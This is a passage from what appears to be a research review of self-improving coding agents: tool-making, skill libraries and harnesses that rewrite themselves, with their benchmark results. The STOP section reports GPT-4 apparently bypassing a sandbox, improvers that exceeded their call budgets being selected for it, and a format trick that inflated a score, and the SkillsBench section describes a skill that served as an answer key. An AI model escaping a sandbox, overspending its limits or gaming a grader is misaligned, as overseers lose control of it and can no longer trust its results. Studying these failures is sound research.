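A tool can save more work than it takes to build, even within a single task. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent that could only run terminal commands. They told it that it could write its own tools and that these did not need to be general. After every step, they sent it a short reminder to consider whether a new tool would help.

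Some of the tools improved on standard commands. The usual command for replacing text reports success even if it doesn't find the text, so an agent may believe it has fixed a bug when nothing has changed. The agent's own editing tool prints a warning instead. Other tools were made for one job, such as a program that displays library catalogue records in a readable form. The agent could not have known that it needed this program until it was well into working on the bug.

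On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, tool-making raised pass@1 from 70.6% to 75.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 65.0% to 68.4% with GPT-5. The cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68 with Claude and barely changed with GPT-5. Xia and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the improvement on 50 of the problems. Claude solved 62% without tools, 64% when only the initial instructions mentioned tool-making, and 76% when a reminder about tool-making followed every step. It wrote an average of 2.9 tools per problem without the reminder and 3.3 with it.

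The agent made nearly the same number of tools in both versions but gained 2 points in one and 14 in the other. The reminders may have led to better tools, or the agent may have benefited from stopping to think after every step. The comparison did not include an agent that received reminders to reflect but could not write tools, which would help to separate these explanations. The 14-point gain shrinks to about 5 points on the full benchmark.

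Weak models did worse with the same instructions. GPT-5-Nano fell from 44% to 14% because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Together with GPT-3.5's failures in LATM, this suggests that tool-making helps only models above a certain level of ability.

By design, the agent discards its tools when each task ends, so the tools it builds while fixing one bug can't help it fix the next. Xia and colleagues suggest saving the useful tools as skills for later tasks, but leave that for future work.

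### Skills from people and skills from models

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much stored skills help and whether it matters who writes them. Its 87 tasks cover fields from cybersecurity to office work. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness, and every combination improved. People wrote each skill for a type of problem, not for the particular task, so this is good evidence that a stored procedure can help on work its author never saw.

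For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the model write the skills. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Harness and model | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Skills people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
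| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Li and colleagues read a sample of the runs to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so their content could not have affected the result. In one run with Claude, the agent spent the whole attempt writing the skill. It had already produced a correct file but never submitted one, because it had been told not to solve the task.

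When agents did use the skills, they tended to trust them. One skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object contained a firm statement that the measurements were in millimetres, and both attempts that used it gave an answer wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the grading to accept answers based on millimetres too. The clearest success was really an answer key for one task, because it listed the exact parts of the program to repair and the labels that the grader would check.

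The drop of 8 to 12 points therefore reflects a combination of bad advice, skills that the agents never opened, and interference from the test itself. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, reports an average drop of only 1.3 points for an earlier version of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that the tasks, skills and environments differ between versions, so the larger drop does not necessarily mean that models have become worse at writing skills.

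The test also requires an agent to write down a procedure before it has done the work, whereas Voyager saves a program only after it has succeeded. *SkillsBench* is therefore strong evidence against writing procedures in advance, but much weaker evidence about saving programs that have already worked. It also doesn't measure reuse across tasks, because each set of generated skills was used only for the task it was written for.

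### Reuse in newer agents

Agents in 2026 reuse tools they wrote earlier. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) counted the tools that agents made during office tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 made 21 tools, used 19 of them at least once and used 12 in later tasks. GPT-5.5 made 12, used 10 and used 6 in later tasks. On another benchmark, GPT-5.5 used every tool it made in later tasks. These reuse rates are far higher than any in LEGO-Prover or TroVE.

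Yet on both benchmarks, agents did not score detectably higher on tasks where they called their own tools than they did on the same tasks with ordinary terminal commands. The stored tools were also no more reliable than newly written commands. With Opus, 94.0% of calls to stored tools succeeded, compared with 95.3% of new commands; with GPT-5.5, it was 83.7% compared with 88.3%. A likely reason is that these models write short programs so easily that storing one saves them little. If so, stored tools will help most when the program is long or took many attempts to get right.

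*From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) followed an agent that operates GIMP, an image editor. After 35 rounds its library held 27 skills, and the agent looked up at least one in 82.4% of its runs. In 43.3% of the lookups, the skill came from a different task. The logs show when the agent fetched a skill but not whether it followed the instructions, so we can't tell from them whether the skills improved its work. One task, making a background transparent, led to three related skills. Failures on that task kept triggering changes to the library, but the agent's performance on it didn't improve.

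### What happens as the library grows

A larger library offers more to reuse but also makes the right tool harder to find. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compared two models that wrote their own skills across five fields. GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly small library and called its skills often. The older GPT-4o saved more skills but used them less, because it tended to write a narrow procedure for each task instead of combining related ones.

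*Selm* (2026) tracked one library round by round on spreadsheet tasks. With five skills, the agent scored 17.5% on the tasks used to guide changes. Adding five more skills did not change the score. In the next round, the system added two skills and marked down four that had received bad feedback, and the score rose to 30.0%. Since both changes came in the same round, the rise could be due to either. With the final library, the agent scored 36.4%, compared with 30.0% for an agent with no skills.

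*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) found that skill libraries kept growing throughout a run unless the system deleted or merged skills. Deletion kept the libraries small and merging slowed their growth, but merged skills could lose details that mattered for particular tasks, such as which less precise number formats the agent must not use when multiplying matrices.

The *SkillsBench* results show a similar pattern for skills written by people. Tasks that came with one skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. These were different tasks, so the number of skills may not explain the difference. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this more directly by keeping the tasks the same. Agents did best when the researchers told them to load the right skills. They did worse when they had to decide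 for themselves, and worse again when the researchers mixed in irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000, even though the agent was never given more than five at once.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, reports that retrieval repeatedly gets worse at moderate library sizes. Sorting skills into hierarchies delays the problem but has not removed it in general. A large library also takes up space in the context window. This matters for compounding because each new tool makes every earlier one slightly harder to find, and at some size, adding another may hurt the agent more than it helps.

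### How deeply tools build on tools

Most of the reuse counts so far record tasks that called a stored tool. Compounding depends more on tools that call other tools, for which there is much less evidence. LATM's tools never called one another, and Live-SWE-agent's tools don't last long enough to form more than a few layers. Voyager's skills could call earlier skills, but its published scores don't isolate the effect of this. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues did not rule out that LEGO-Prover's lemmas contributed to other lemmas inside the component that refines the library.

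The benchmark *SkillCraft* (2026) tests more directly whether agents build and reuse skills. Each task repeats the same substructure several times and limits the agent's budget, so an agent that combines simple tools into a reusable skill has an advantage over one that starts afresh each time. The benchmark also examines how deep these combinations go and whether they carry over to similar tasks.

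Retrieval also becomes harder when tools are built on other tools in deep stacks. If a user asks an agent to cancel an order, a search by meaning will find the cancellation tool, but it may miss the tool that looks up the order number, which the user never mentioned. *LIBRA* (2026) finds such dependencies by experiment. It runs one tool with a value that another tool supplied, then again with an unrelated value, and records a dependency only if the first run succeeds and the second fails. When an agent later retrieves a tool, the system also ranks the tools it depends on higher. This improved retrieval on three benchmarks with three models.

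To measure compounding, researchers would need to record which earlier tools each new tool calls and how many tokens the agent used to build it. They could then delete the earlier tools and have the agent build the same tool again. If the second attempt took about as many tokens as the first, the library had not made the agent any better at building tools, even if the agent often called the tools in it.

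## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that stores tools and skills adds to its harness but leaves most of it unchanged. Since 2025, researchers have built agents that also repeatedly rewrite the rest of the harness, including the prompt, the loop that handles tool calls and the rules for recovering from errors. An edit to one of these parts can affect every task the agent attempts, including its next edit to itself.

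### The propose-test-keep algorithm

Most of these systems run a version of the same algorithm:

```
archive = [starting agent]
repeat for a set number of rounds:
    parent   = pick an agent from the archive
    failures = the parent's records of tasks it failed
    edit     = the parent's proposed change to its own code
    child    = the parent's code with the edit applied
    score    = the child's results on a set of tasks
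    keep the child in the archive, or discard it
return the best agent in the archive
```

A child agent that enters the archive can become a parent in a later round, when it uses its changed code to write the next edit. The agents usually cannot change the outer program, which picks parents, runs the tests and manages the archive.

The first two of these systems were SICA, from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), and the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, or DGM (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed in June 2026, the *Mendel Gödel Machine*, or MGM (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in August, and ELITE, from *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), in November. The five systems carry out the steps differently.

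| System | What it edits | Which parent it builds on | What decides whether a change survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its whole codebase | The best-scoring agent so far | Every version stays on file, but only the best one becomes a parent |
| DGM | Its whole codebase | A random draw that favours high scores and few children | The child must still be able to edit code |
| Self-Harness | One file of instructions and settings | The current harness | Results on two sets of tasks: neither may get worse and at least one must improve |
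| MGM | Its whole codebase | A random draw that favours agents whose descendants do well | Task results steer later draws |
| ELITE | Its whole codebase | The current agent | Automatic checks that the code works, with no benchmark tasks |

Always building on the best agent risks a dead end, because a useful change may lower the score until another change complements it. DGM therefore keeps weak agents in the archive and draws parents at random, giving each agent the weight

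*w* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *α* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. Once it has four children, its weight drops to 0.1. A childless agent that solves only 20% of its tasks gets about 0.05, so the search still returns to it occasionally.

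### SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA started with tools for opening files, overwriting them and running terminal commands. It ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o3-mini handled some of the reasoning. Robeyns and colleagues ran it for 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. Half of each agent's score depended on how many tasks it solved, a quarter on cost and a quarter on speed.

On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SICA's success rate rose unevenly from 17% to a peak of 53%. It was 22% after three rounds, jumped to 38% in the fourth, and fell to 27% by the eighth. It then reached 47%, stayed in the mid-40s, fell to 27% again in round 13, and ended with scores of 53% and 51%. With only 50 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 7 points, so the smaller rises and falls mean little.

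SICA soon replaced whole-file overwriting with tools that change a range of lines or apply a list of changes. In round 9, when its score jumped by 20 points, it added a program that parses Python code to find where a name is defined. Part of the overall gain came from the test's five-minute limit on each task. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the limit probably made the starting score understate the model's ability, and that much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper editing. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, SICA improved little. The main agent often passed the question to o3-mini, which already did well without help.

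DGM takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so DGM tests the changes instead. It began with two tools, one for terminal commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files. In each round, OpenAI's o1 model read the record of a failed task and described one general improvement in the style of a bug report. The parent agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then made that change to its own code.

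Each child first attempted 10 tasks to show that it could still edit code. Those that passed attempted 50 more, and the most promising attempted another 140. A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

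Scores fell twice in the lineage of DGM's best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, when a child did worse than its parent but later had better descendants. A search that always built on the best agent would probably have abandoned both of these children. Zhang and colleagues tried that policy, and it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. Keeping only the latest working agent gave 23.0%, and having the original agent write every edit gave 39.0%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 39.7% and 39.0% could easily be chance, but the benefit of keeping an archive looks large.

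The improved harness also helped models that DGM had not used in the search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19.0% with the starting harness to 59.5%, and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. The same harness raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, although the search had used no Polyglot tasks.

The SICA and DGM results are early, and both systems ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. DGM began with a deliberately simple agent. OpenHands, an open-source agent built by people, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model, so DGM had roughly caught up with good human engineering after starting far behind it.

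### Learning from patterns of failure

Self-Harness looks for patterns across failed runs, because an agent that studies a single failure may fix something peculiar to that task. It groups runs that ended for the same reason and had the same behaviour behind them. Two runs that both hit a time limit may go into different groups, because an agent that repeats a broken command needs a different fix from one that keeps reading files and never starts work. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one pattern. If more than one edit passes the tests, the system merges the ones that pass.

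Zhang and colleagues tested Self-Harness with three models on Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs that involve several apps. The agents started with a minimal harness. Each model worked from its failures on some of the tasks and never saw its records on the rest. The table shows success rates on these held-out tasks before and after Self-Harness.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
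|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

The system ran every proposed edit on the tasks that Zhang and colleagues call held-out and rejected any edit that lowered the score, so the tasks were not strictly held out. Some edits will have passed by luck, so the gains are probably somewhat too high. Luck is unlikely to explain GLM-5's rise of 37 points on 90 AppWorld tasks, but it could easily account for a rise of 1.5 points on SWE-bench.

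MGM draws on more evidence. It can edit an agent in response to a single failure, but it can also compare the agent's attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on five parts of its harness, any of which could be at fault. If it also fails a second task that shares only two of those parts, and the same defect caused both failures, the defect must involve those two parts. These comparisons need no extra test runs because the archive already holds records of the attempts.

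Liu and colleagues used MGM to improve a harness for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raising its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same harness scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though some of that score is due to the change of model. The harness evolved on Polyglot, so the 42.5-point gain is weaker evidence of how well it would do on new tasks. Liu and colleagues also report that MGM's improvements carry over to unseen benchmarks better than those of earlier systems.

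### ELITE: improvement without test tasks

Running every child on dozens of tasks is usually the most expensive step of the algorithm, and ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate) skips it. In each round, the model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a weakness it has identified in the code. Seven copies of the current agent each implement one proposal. Automatic checks then discard any copy that doesn't compile, can't load its tools or has changed files outside the permitted area.

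The agent next compares the changes in the surviving copies, looking for ones that work well together and ones that duplicate each other, conflict, are unfinished or add needless complexity. It reads the full code of the one to three most promising copies, and reads more only if something useful is missing. It then writes the compatible changes into the original agent as a single new version. This version must pass further checks, such as whether tool calls and their results match. If it fails, the current agent goes on to the next round unchanged.

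Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with DGM and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which judges an agent by how well its descendants do. All three started from the same agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The main test was 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software-engineering tasks. The scores in the table are averages over three complete runs of each system, but the search times and costs for DGM and HGM come from one run each.

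| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search time | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE finished less than two tasks behind HGM. DGM and HGM had used the same 60 tasks to guide their searches, running agents on them about 800 times. On the two benchmarks that none of the systems had used, DGM and HGM scored about the same as the starting agent, while ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points. These sets have only 50 tasks each, but ELITE's worst run on SWE-bench Verified (72%) beat the best run of DGM or HGM (68%).

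The times depend on how much each system did in parallel, so cost is the fairer comparison. DGM cost $45 in this run, compared with $22,000 in the original experiment, because this run used a much cheaper model and a shorter search.

With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro. Its score rose from 33.3% to 45.6%, while DGM reached 50.0% and HGM 48.3%. ELITE again did best on the other two benchmarks. It also improved an agent that was already good, the established open-source harness mini-swe-agent running Claude Opus 5.5. The agent's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 6 on Polyglot.

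ELITE's advantage on new tasks may come as much from combining changes as from ignoring scores. One of Ren and colleagues' variants ran the seven copies on 30 of the Pro tasks in each round and kept the best one whole. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0% on Polyglot, below the starting agent, which supports the idea that testing made DGM and HGM fit their 60 tasks too closely. But in another variant, the model chose one copy by reading the code, without any scores, and that agent didn't improve on Polyglot either. Each variant had only one run.

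The automatic checks were essential. Without them, the final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro and did much worse than the starting agent on the other two benchmarks. ELITE doesn't need benchmark scores, but it still needs to run the code. It also relies on the model's existing knowledge of programming, which probably includes how people build coding agents. That knowledge may be enough to find an obvious flaw in a simple harness, but it is less likely to reveal one that appears only in long tasks.

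### What the agents change

The edits are mostly ordinary software improvements, and the same few kinds recur across systems.

| Kind of edit | Examples |
|---|---|
| File editing | SICA and DGM learned to change part of a file instead of overwriting all of it |
| Running commands | An ELITE agent began to receive complete output and error codes; Self-Harness told GLM-5 to make its settings last from one command to the next |
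| Finding code and tests | SICA wrote its program for locating names; an ELITE agent picked out the 2 relevant test files from 176 |
| Retries | DGM tried again after an empty patch; Self-Harness told Qwen3.5 never to repeat a failed command exactly |
| Context handling | DGM summarised older messages when the context window was full |
| Checking | An ELITE agent checked Python files for errors as soon as it wrote them; another reviewed its own patch before finishing |

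Many of the Self-Harness edits were only a sentence or two of instructions, and they differed by model. MiniMax M2.5 tended to explore until it ran out of time, so its new harness included instructions to create a first version of the required file early and to change course after 50 tool calls. Qwen3.5 had trouble recovering from errors. In one task, it repeatedly failed to edit a script it needed, then deleted the script and stopped. Under the new harness, an error triggered a reminder to produce the missing file, and the agent wrote the script again and tested it.

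ELITE's edits show why merging modified copies of an agent can be better than choosing one. One copy added error codes to the results of its commands but still stalled when a command produced a lot of output. Another could read long output but didn't report error codes. The merged version returned all 100,000 lines of a test command's output along with the correct code. Merging also corrected a dangerous change in one copy, which had learned to accept near matches when replacing text. When told to replace `timeout_s`, which wasn't in the file, that copy replaced `timeout_ms`. The merged version ignored only differences in spaces at the ends of lines.

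### Whether later edits depend on earlier ones

If each edit makes new edits possible, a long run can reach changes that a short one cannot. If the edits are independent, the agent is working through a list that it could have tackled in any order. Zhang and colleagues print the code of the six changes that led to DGM's best SWE-bench agent, so we can check:

1. Try again, up to three times in all, if the patch is empty or changes only test files.
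2. View a chosen range of lines.
3. Replace a passage of text without overwriting the file.
4. Summarise older messages when the context window is full.
5. Produce up to three usable patches, run the project's existing tests on each and submit the best.
6. Show the agent its earlier patches and their test results before it tries again.

Change 5 rewrites the retry loop from change 1, and change 6 uses the patches and test scores that change 5 saves. The other three changes seem independent, since an agent can summarise its messages whether or not it can view a range of lines. So after 80 rounds, the longest chain of dependent changes is three steps (1, 5 and 6). A programmer could have written all three at once, so even this sequence was not strictly necessary. Part of the gain from changes 5 and 6 may come just from extra attempts at each task.

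ELITE's first successful round offers another test, because all seven changes started from the same agent. Ren and colleagues later ran each changed copy on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, 24 of which the starting agent had failed. Six of the changes each cut the failures to between 10 and 14, while the seventh nearly broke the agent, which then solved only two tasks. If each useful change had independently fixed about half of the failures, any three together would have left about three, but the merged agent still failed 11. The changes seem to have overlapped heavily, perhaps because the starting harness had a few glaring faults that could be worked around in many ways.

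This also explains why most of that run's gain came from its first accepted update, which raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four together added 5 points, though two of them lowered the score. In the run that began with mini-swe-agent, the first accepted update added less than 2 points, and the score then climbed to 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. A better starting harness has fewer obvious faults to fix, so progress depends more on accumulating small changes.

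Edits can also reinforce one another without having to come in a particular order. Liu and colleagues use a simple model in which a harness has many settings, each right or wrong, and a task succeeds only if all the settings it needs are right. If *d* of *L* settings are wrong and a task needs *k*, its chance of success is

((*L* − *d*) / *L*)ᵏ

Suppose an agent has 100 settings, and each task requires five of them to be correct. With 20 settings wrong, the agent solves 33% of tasks, and correcting one setting adds 2 percentage points. With only one wrong, it solves 95%, and correcting it adds 5 points. Each correction adds more than the last, even though the agent could make them in any order. However, this pattern follows from the example's assumptions, and ELITE's first round showed the opposite, with the combined changes adding less than the sum of their separate gains.

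SICA's later changes seem to depend more weakly on its earlier ones. Robeyns and colleagues found that the agent's early ideas heavily influenced its later ones, which were often variations on the same theme. When the agent started with a poor idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, its later suggestions tended to be worse too. The order mattered because the agent read its own history, not because later code needed earlier code to work.

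A direct test would be to rebuild DGM's best agent with some of its changes left out. If change 6 depends on change 5, change 5 depends on change 1, and the other three can each be included or left out, there are 32 possible versions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running one agent on 60 tasks costs $350, so testing all 32 would cost about $11,000, half as much as the original run.

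## Whether an improved agent is better at improving

A rewritten harness can raise an agent's benchmark score without making the agent better at writing the next edit. In systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same agents do the tasks and make the edits, so the scores can't distinguish task ability from editing ability. Researchers can separate the two by having the old and new agents each try to improve the same starting agent and comparing the results.

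### The improver-swap test

Suppose an agent has spent 50 rounds rewriting its own harness. Take two identical copies of some starting agent. The original agent works on one copy and the rewritten agent on the other, with the same model, the same number of rounds and the same amount of money to spend. Researchers then score the results on held-out tasks. If *S*(*I*) is the expected score of the best agent that improver *I* produces, the rewritten agent passes when

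*S*(*I*_new) > *S*(*I*_old)

It also passes if it reaches the same score in fewer rounds.

To test whether an improved agent is better at improving, it and its predecessor have to start from the same code. An agent that edits its own improved code begins with a higher score, so it may finish higher even if its edits are no better than its predecessor's. It may also seem worse at improving than it is, because its predecessor has already made the easy fixes. Each agent also needs several runs, since one lucky early edit can affect the rest of the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control, in which the original agent wrote every edit, came close to this test, but each side had only one run.

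A pass shows that the agent became a better improver once. To estimate the compounding ratio *r*, researchers need to measure two successive gains in improving ability, which requires at least three generations of improver.

### An improver that rewrites itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran an early version of this comparison. Their improver is a short program that takes a scoring function *u*, an existing solution *s* and a language model *L*, and returns a new solution:

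*s*′ = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)

The first improver, which they call the seed, simply asks the model for several better versions of the solution and returns the one with the highest score. But an improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself. To do that it needs a score for improvers, and STOP uses the average score of the solutions an improver produces over a set of tasks *D*:

*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

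In each round, the current improver receives its own code as the solution to improve and *û* as the scoring function. Its output becomes the next improver, *I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*), and the model's weights stay fixed.

The main task was to write a program that predicts the labels of new ten-bit strings. Each label depends on whether certain hidden positions contain an odd or even number of ones, and a few of the labels are wrong. The improvers' average score on fresh puzzles rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, a weaker open model. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved the score by at least 3%.

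GPT-3.5 had started ahead, at 65% against GPT-4's 61%, mainly because GPT-4 tended to write elaborate solutions that timed out. GPT-3.5's ideas for better improvers were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some of its improvers replaced random strings in the code, which did little harm to a short puzzle solution but damaged the much longer improver. When most changes did harm, STOP could select an improver that returned its input unchanged, and progress stopped.

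Zelikman and colleagues then compared one of the better GPT-4 improvers, taken after four rounds, with the seed improver on five new tasks. Both worked from the same starting solutions.

| New task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT (a logic problem) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (dividing a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
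| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The rewritten improver passed the swap test on all five tasks, though only narrowly on the last. It was better at improving solutions to small puzzles, but as Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge, that need not make it better at improving improvers. They could have tested this by having both programs rewrite the seed and comparing the results. The rewritten programs also relied mostly on standard search methods, such as keeping a list of the best attempts and building on those. An improver can adopt such a method only once, so a large first gain is little evidence of how large the next will be.

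STOP also showed why researchers have to enforce equal budgets from outside the improver. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, most programs stayed within them at first, but the programs that exceeded them scored higher, so the loop kept them. In another case, a rewritten improver returned its predictions in an unexpected format and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. In 0.42% of 10,000 trial rewrites, GPT-4 appeared to bypass the sandbox, a restricted environment for running code. A warning in the code did not reduce the rate.

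### High scores and productive descendants

Most self-rewriting systems choose which agent to build on partly by its benchmark score. This makes sense if agents that solve more tasks also write better edits. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) checked this assumption by examining how well agents' descendants performed.

They borrow the word "clade" from biology for an agent together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search. Nobody knows this value while the search is running, so HGM estimates it by pooling every test result in the clade so far:

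estimate = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A solves 20 of 50 tasks and its two children solve 30 and 28, while agent B solves 27 and its children solve 22 and 20. B scores higher than A (54% against 40%), but HGM is more likely to build on A because A's clade has 78 passes in 150 attempts (52%) and B's has 69 (46%). HGM draws a plausible value at random for each agent, with a wider spread where it has less evidence, and extends the agent with the highest draw, so it doesn't always pick the one with the highest estimate.

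Wang and colleagues ran HGM, SICA and DGM, then measured the correlation between the rating each system gave an agent and the best score among that agent's descendants. For HGM, they left out the agent's own results and the branch containing the best descendant, so that the rating couldn't include the score it was meant to predict. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. The table weights each agent by the number of test results behind its rating.

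| System | How it judges an agent | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | The agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DGM | The agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| HGM | Pooled results of its clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score accounted for at most a fifth of the variation in how good its descendants became (0.44² ≈ 0.2). HGM's estimate was a better predictor, but much of its advantage on SWE-bench came from the weighting. With all agents weighted equally, the SWE-bench correlations were 0.44 for SICA, 0.41 for DGM and 0.51 for HGM.

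Part of the mismatch comes from how the researchers measured success. The starting agent solved only 40% of the 60 tasks, but every other agent descends from it, so its clade contains the best agent in the search. Early agents generally have low scores and large clades, which weakens the correlation even if later agents are better editors. Scores based on a few tasks are also noisy, which weakens it further.

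The measure also doesn't separate an agent's editing skill from the quality of its code. Each agent in these systems edits its own code, so its descendants may do well because it edits skilfully or because its code is easy to build on. A swap test separates the two by having different editors work on the same code. Even so, the finding is a good reason not to assume that an agent whose benchmark score rises has become better at making improvements.

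Choosing by clade improved the search slightly, at most. After 800 task attempts, HGM's best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 32 for DGM's and 30 for SICA's, although SICA broke down partway through. HGM used less processor time than DGM (517 hours compared with 1,231), partly because it made and tested agents in parallel.

### Moving an improver to a new field

In DGM, agents rewrote their own code but not the instructions for diagnosing failures, which people had written for coding tasks. *Hyperagents* made the diagnosis step editable too by letting the improver rewrite itself as well as the part that does the tasks. The first improver's instructions were a single line telling it to modify any part of the code.

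To measure improving ability, the researchers defined "improvement@k", or imp@k. They fix an improver, give it a starting agent and let it produce up to *k* new agents. They choose the best of these on one set of tasks and test it on another:

imp@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of the starting agent

The improver cannot change itself during this test, so the result reflects only the ability it started with.

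The researchers let agents evolve for 100 rounds on two tasks, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. Then they moved the agents to a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and measured imp@50. They also moved each part of the agent separately. The table gives the median of five runs, on a scale where 1 means agreeing with the human grader every time.

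| What came from the earlier runs | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.130 |
| The task-solving part | 0.100 | 0.000 to 0.560 |
| The improver | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The "nothing" and "the improver" runs had the same starting agent, model and number of rounds, so comparing them isolates the effect of the improver. The evolved improvers had added records of which changes had raised the score, and a memory of lessons from earlier rounds. One entry recorded that the last change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, and included a plan to correct this. Such record-keeping is useful for any task, which is probably why it carried over. In the same test on DGM, with instructions adapted to the earlier jobs, nothing carried over.

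The size of the gain is misleading, though. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its grades in the required format, so an improver could gain a lot just by fixing the output. In another run, an evolved improver started with a good human-built grader and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1% over 200 rounds. The original improver did not attempt the same job, so we can't tell how much of those 4 percentage points came from the earlier evolution.

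The advantage also faded in longer runs. The evolved agents and the original agent each ran for 200 rounds on the grading task, this time with the ability to edit their own improvers. The evolved agents reached 0.640 and the original 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original could apparently make up for the evolved improvers' head start by improving itself. On coding, where DGM already worked well, making the improver editable brought no clear benefit.

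The model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout these experiments. The researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE² and its hidden grade

A stricter swap test would start with an agent that already works well and compare its improver with a strong rival. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, using AIDE², Weco AI's system of two nested loops.

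In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a score to raise. It edits the code repeatedly until it has spent a fixed budget, which covers the model's tokens and running its solutions. The tasks involve training machine learning models, writing algorithms for hard planning problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents. The agent sees a public score while it works, but the system grades its final solution on private data. The agent's overall grade is the average of these private results across all tasks.

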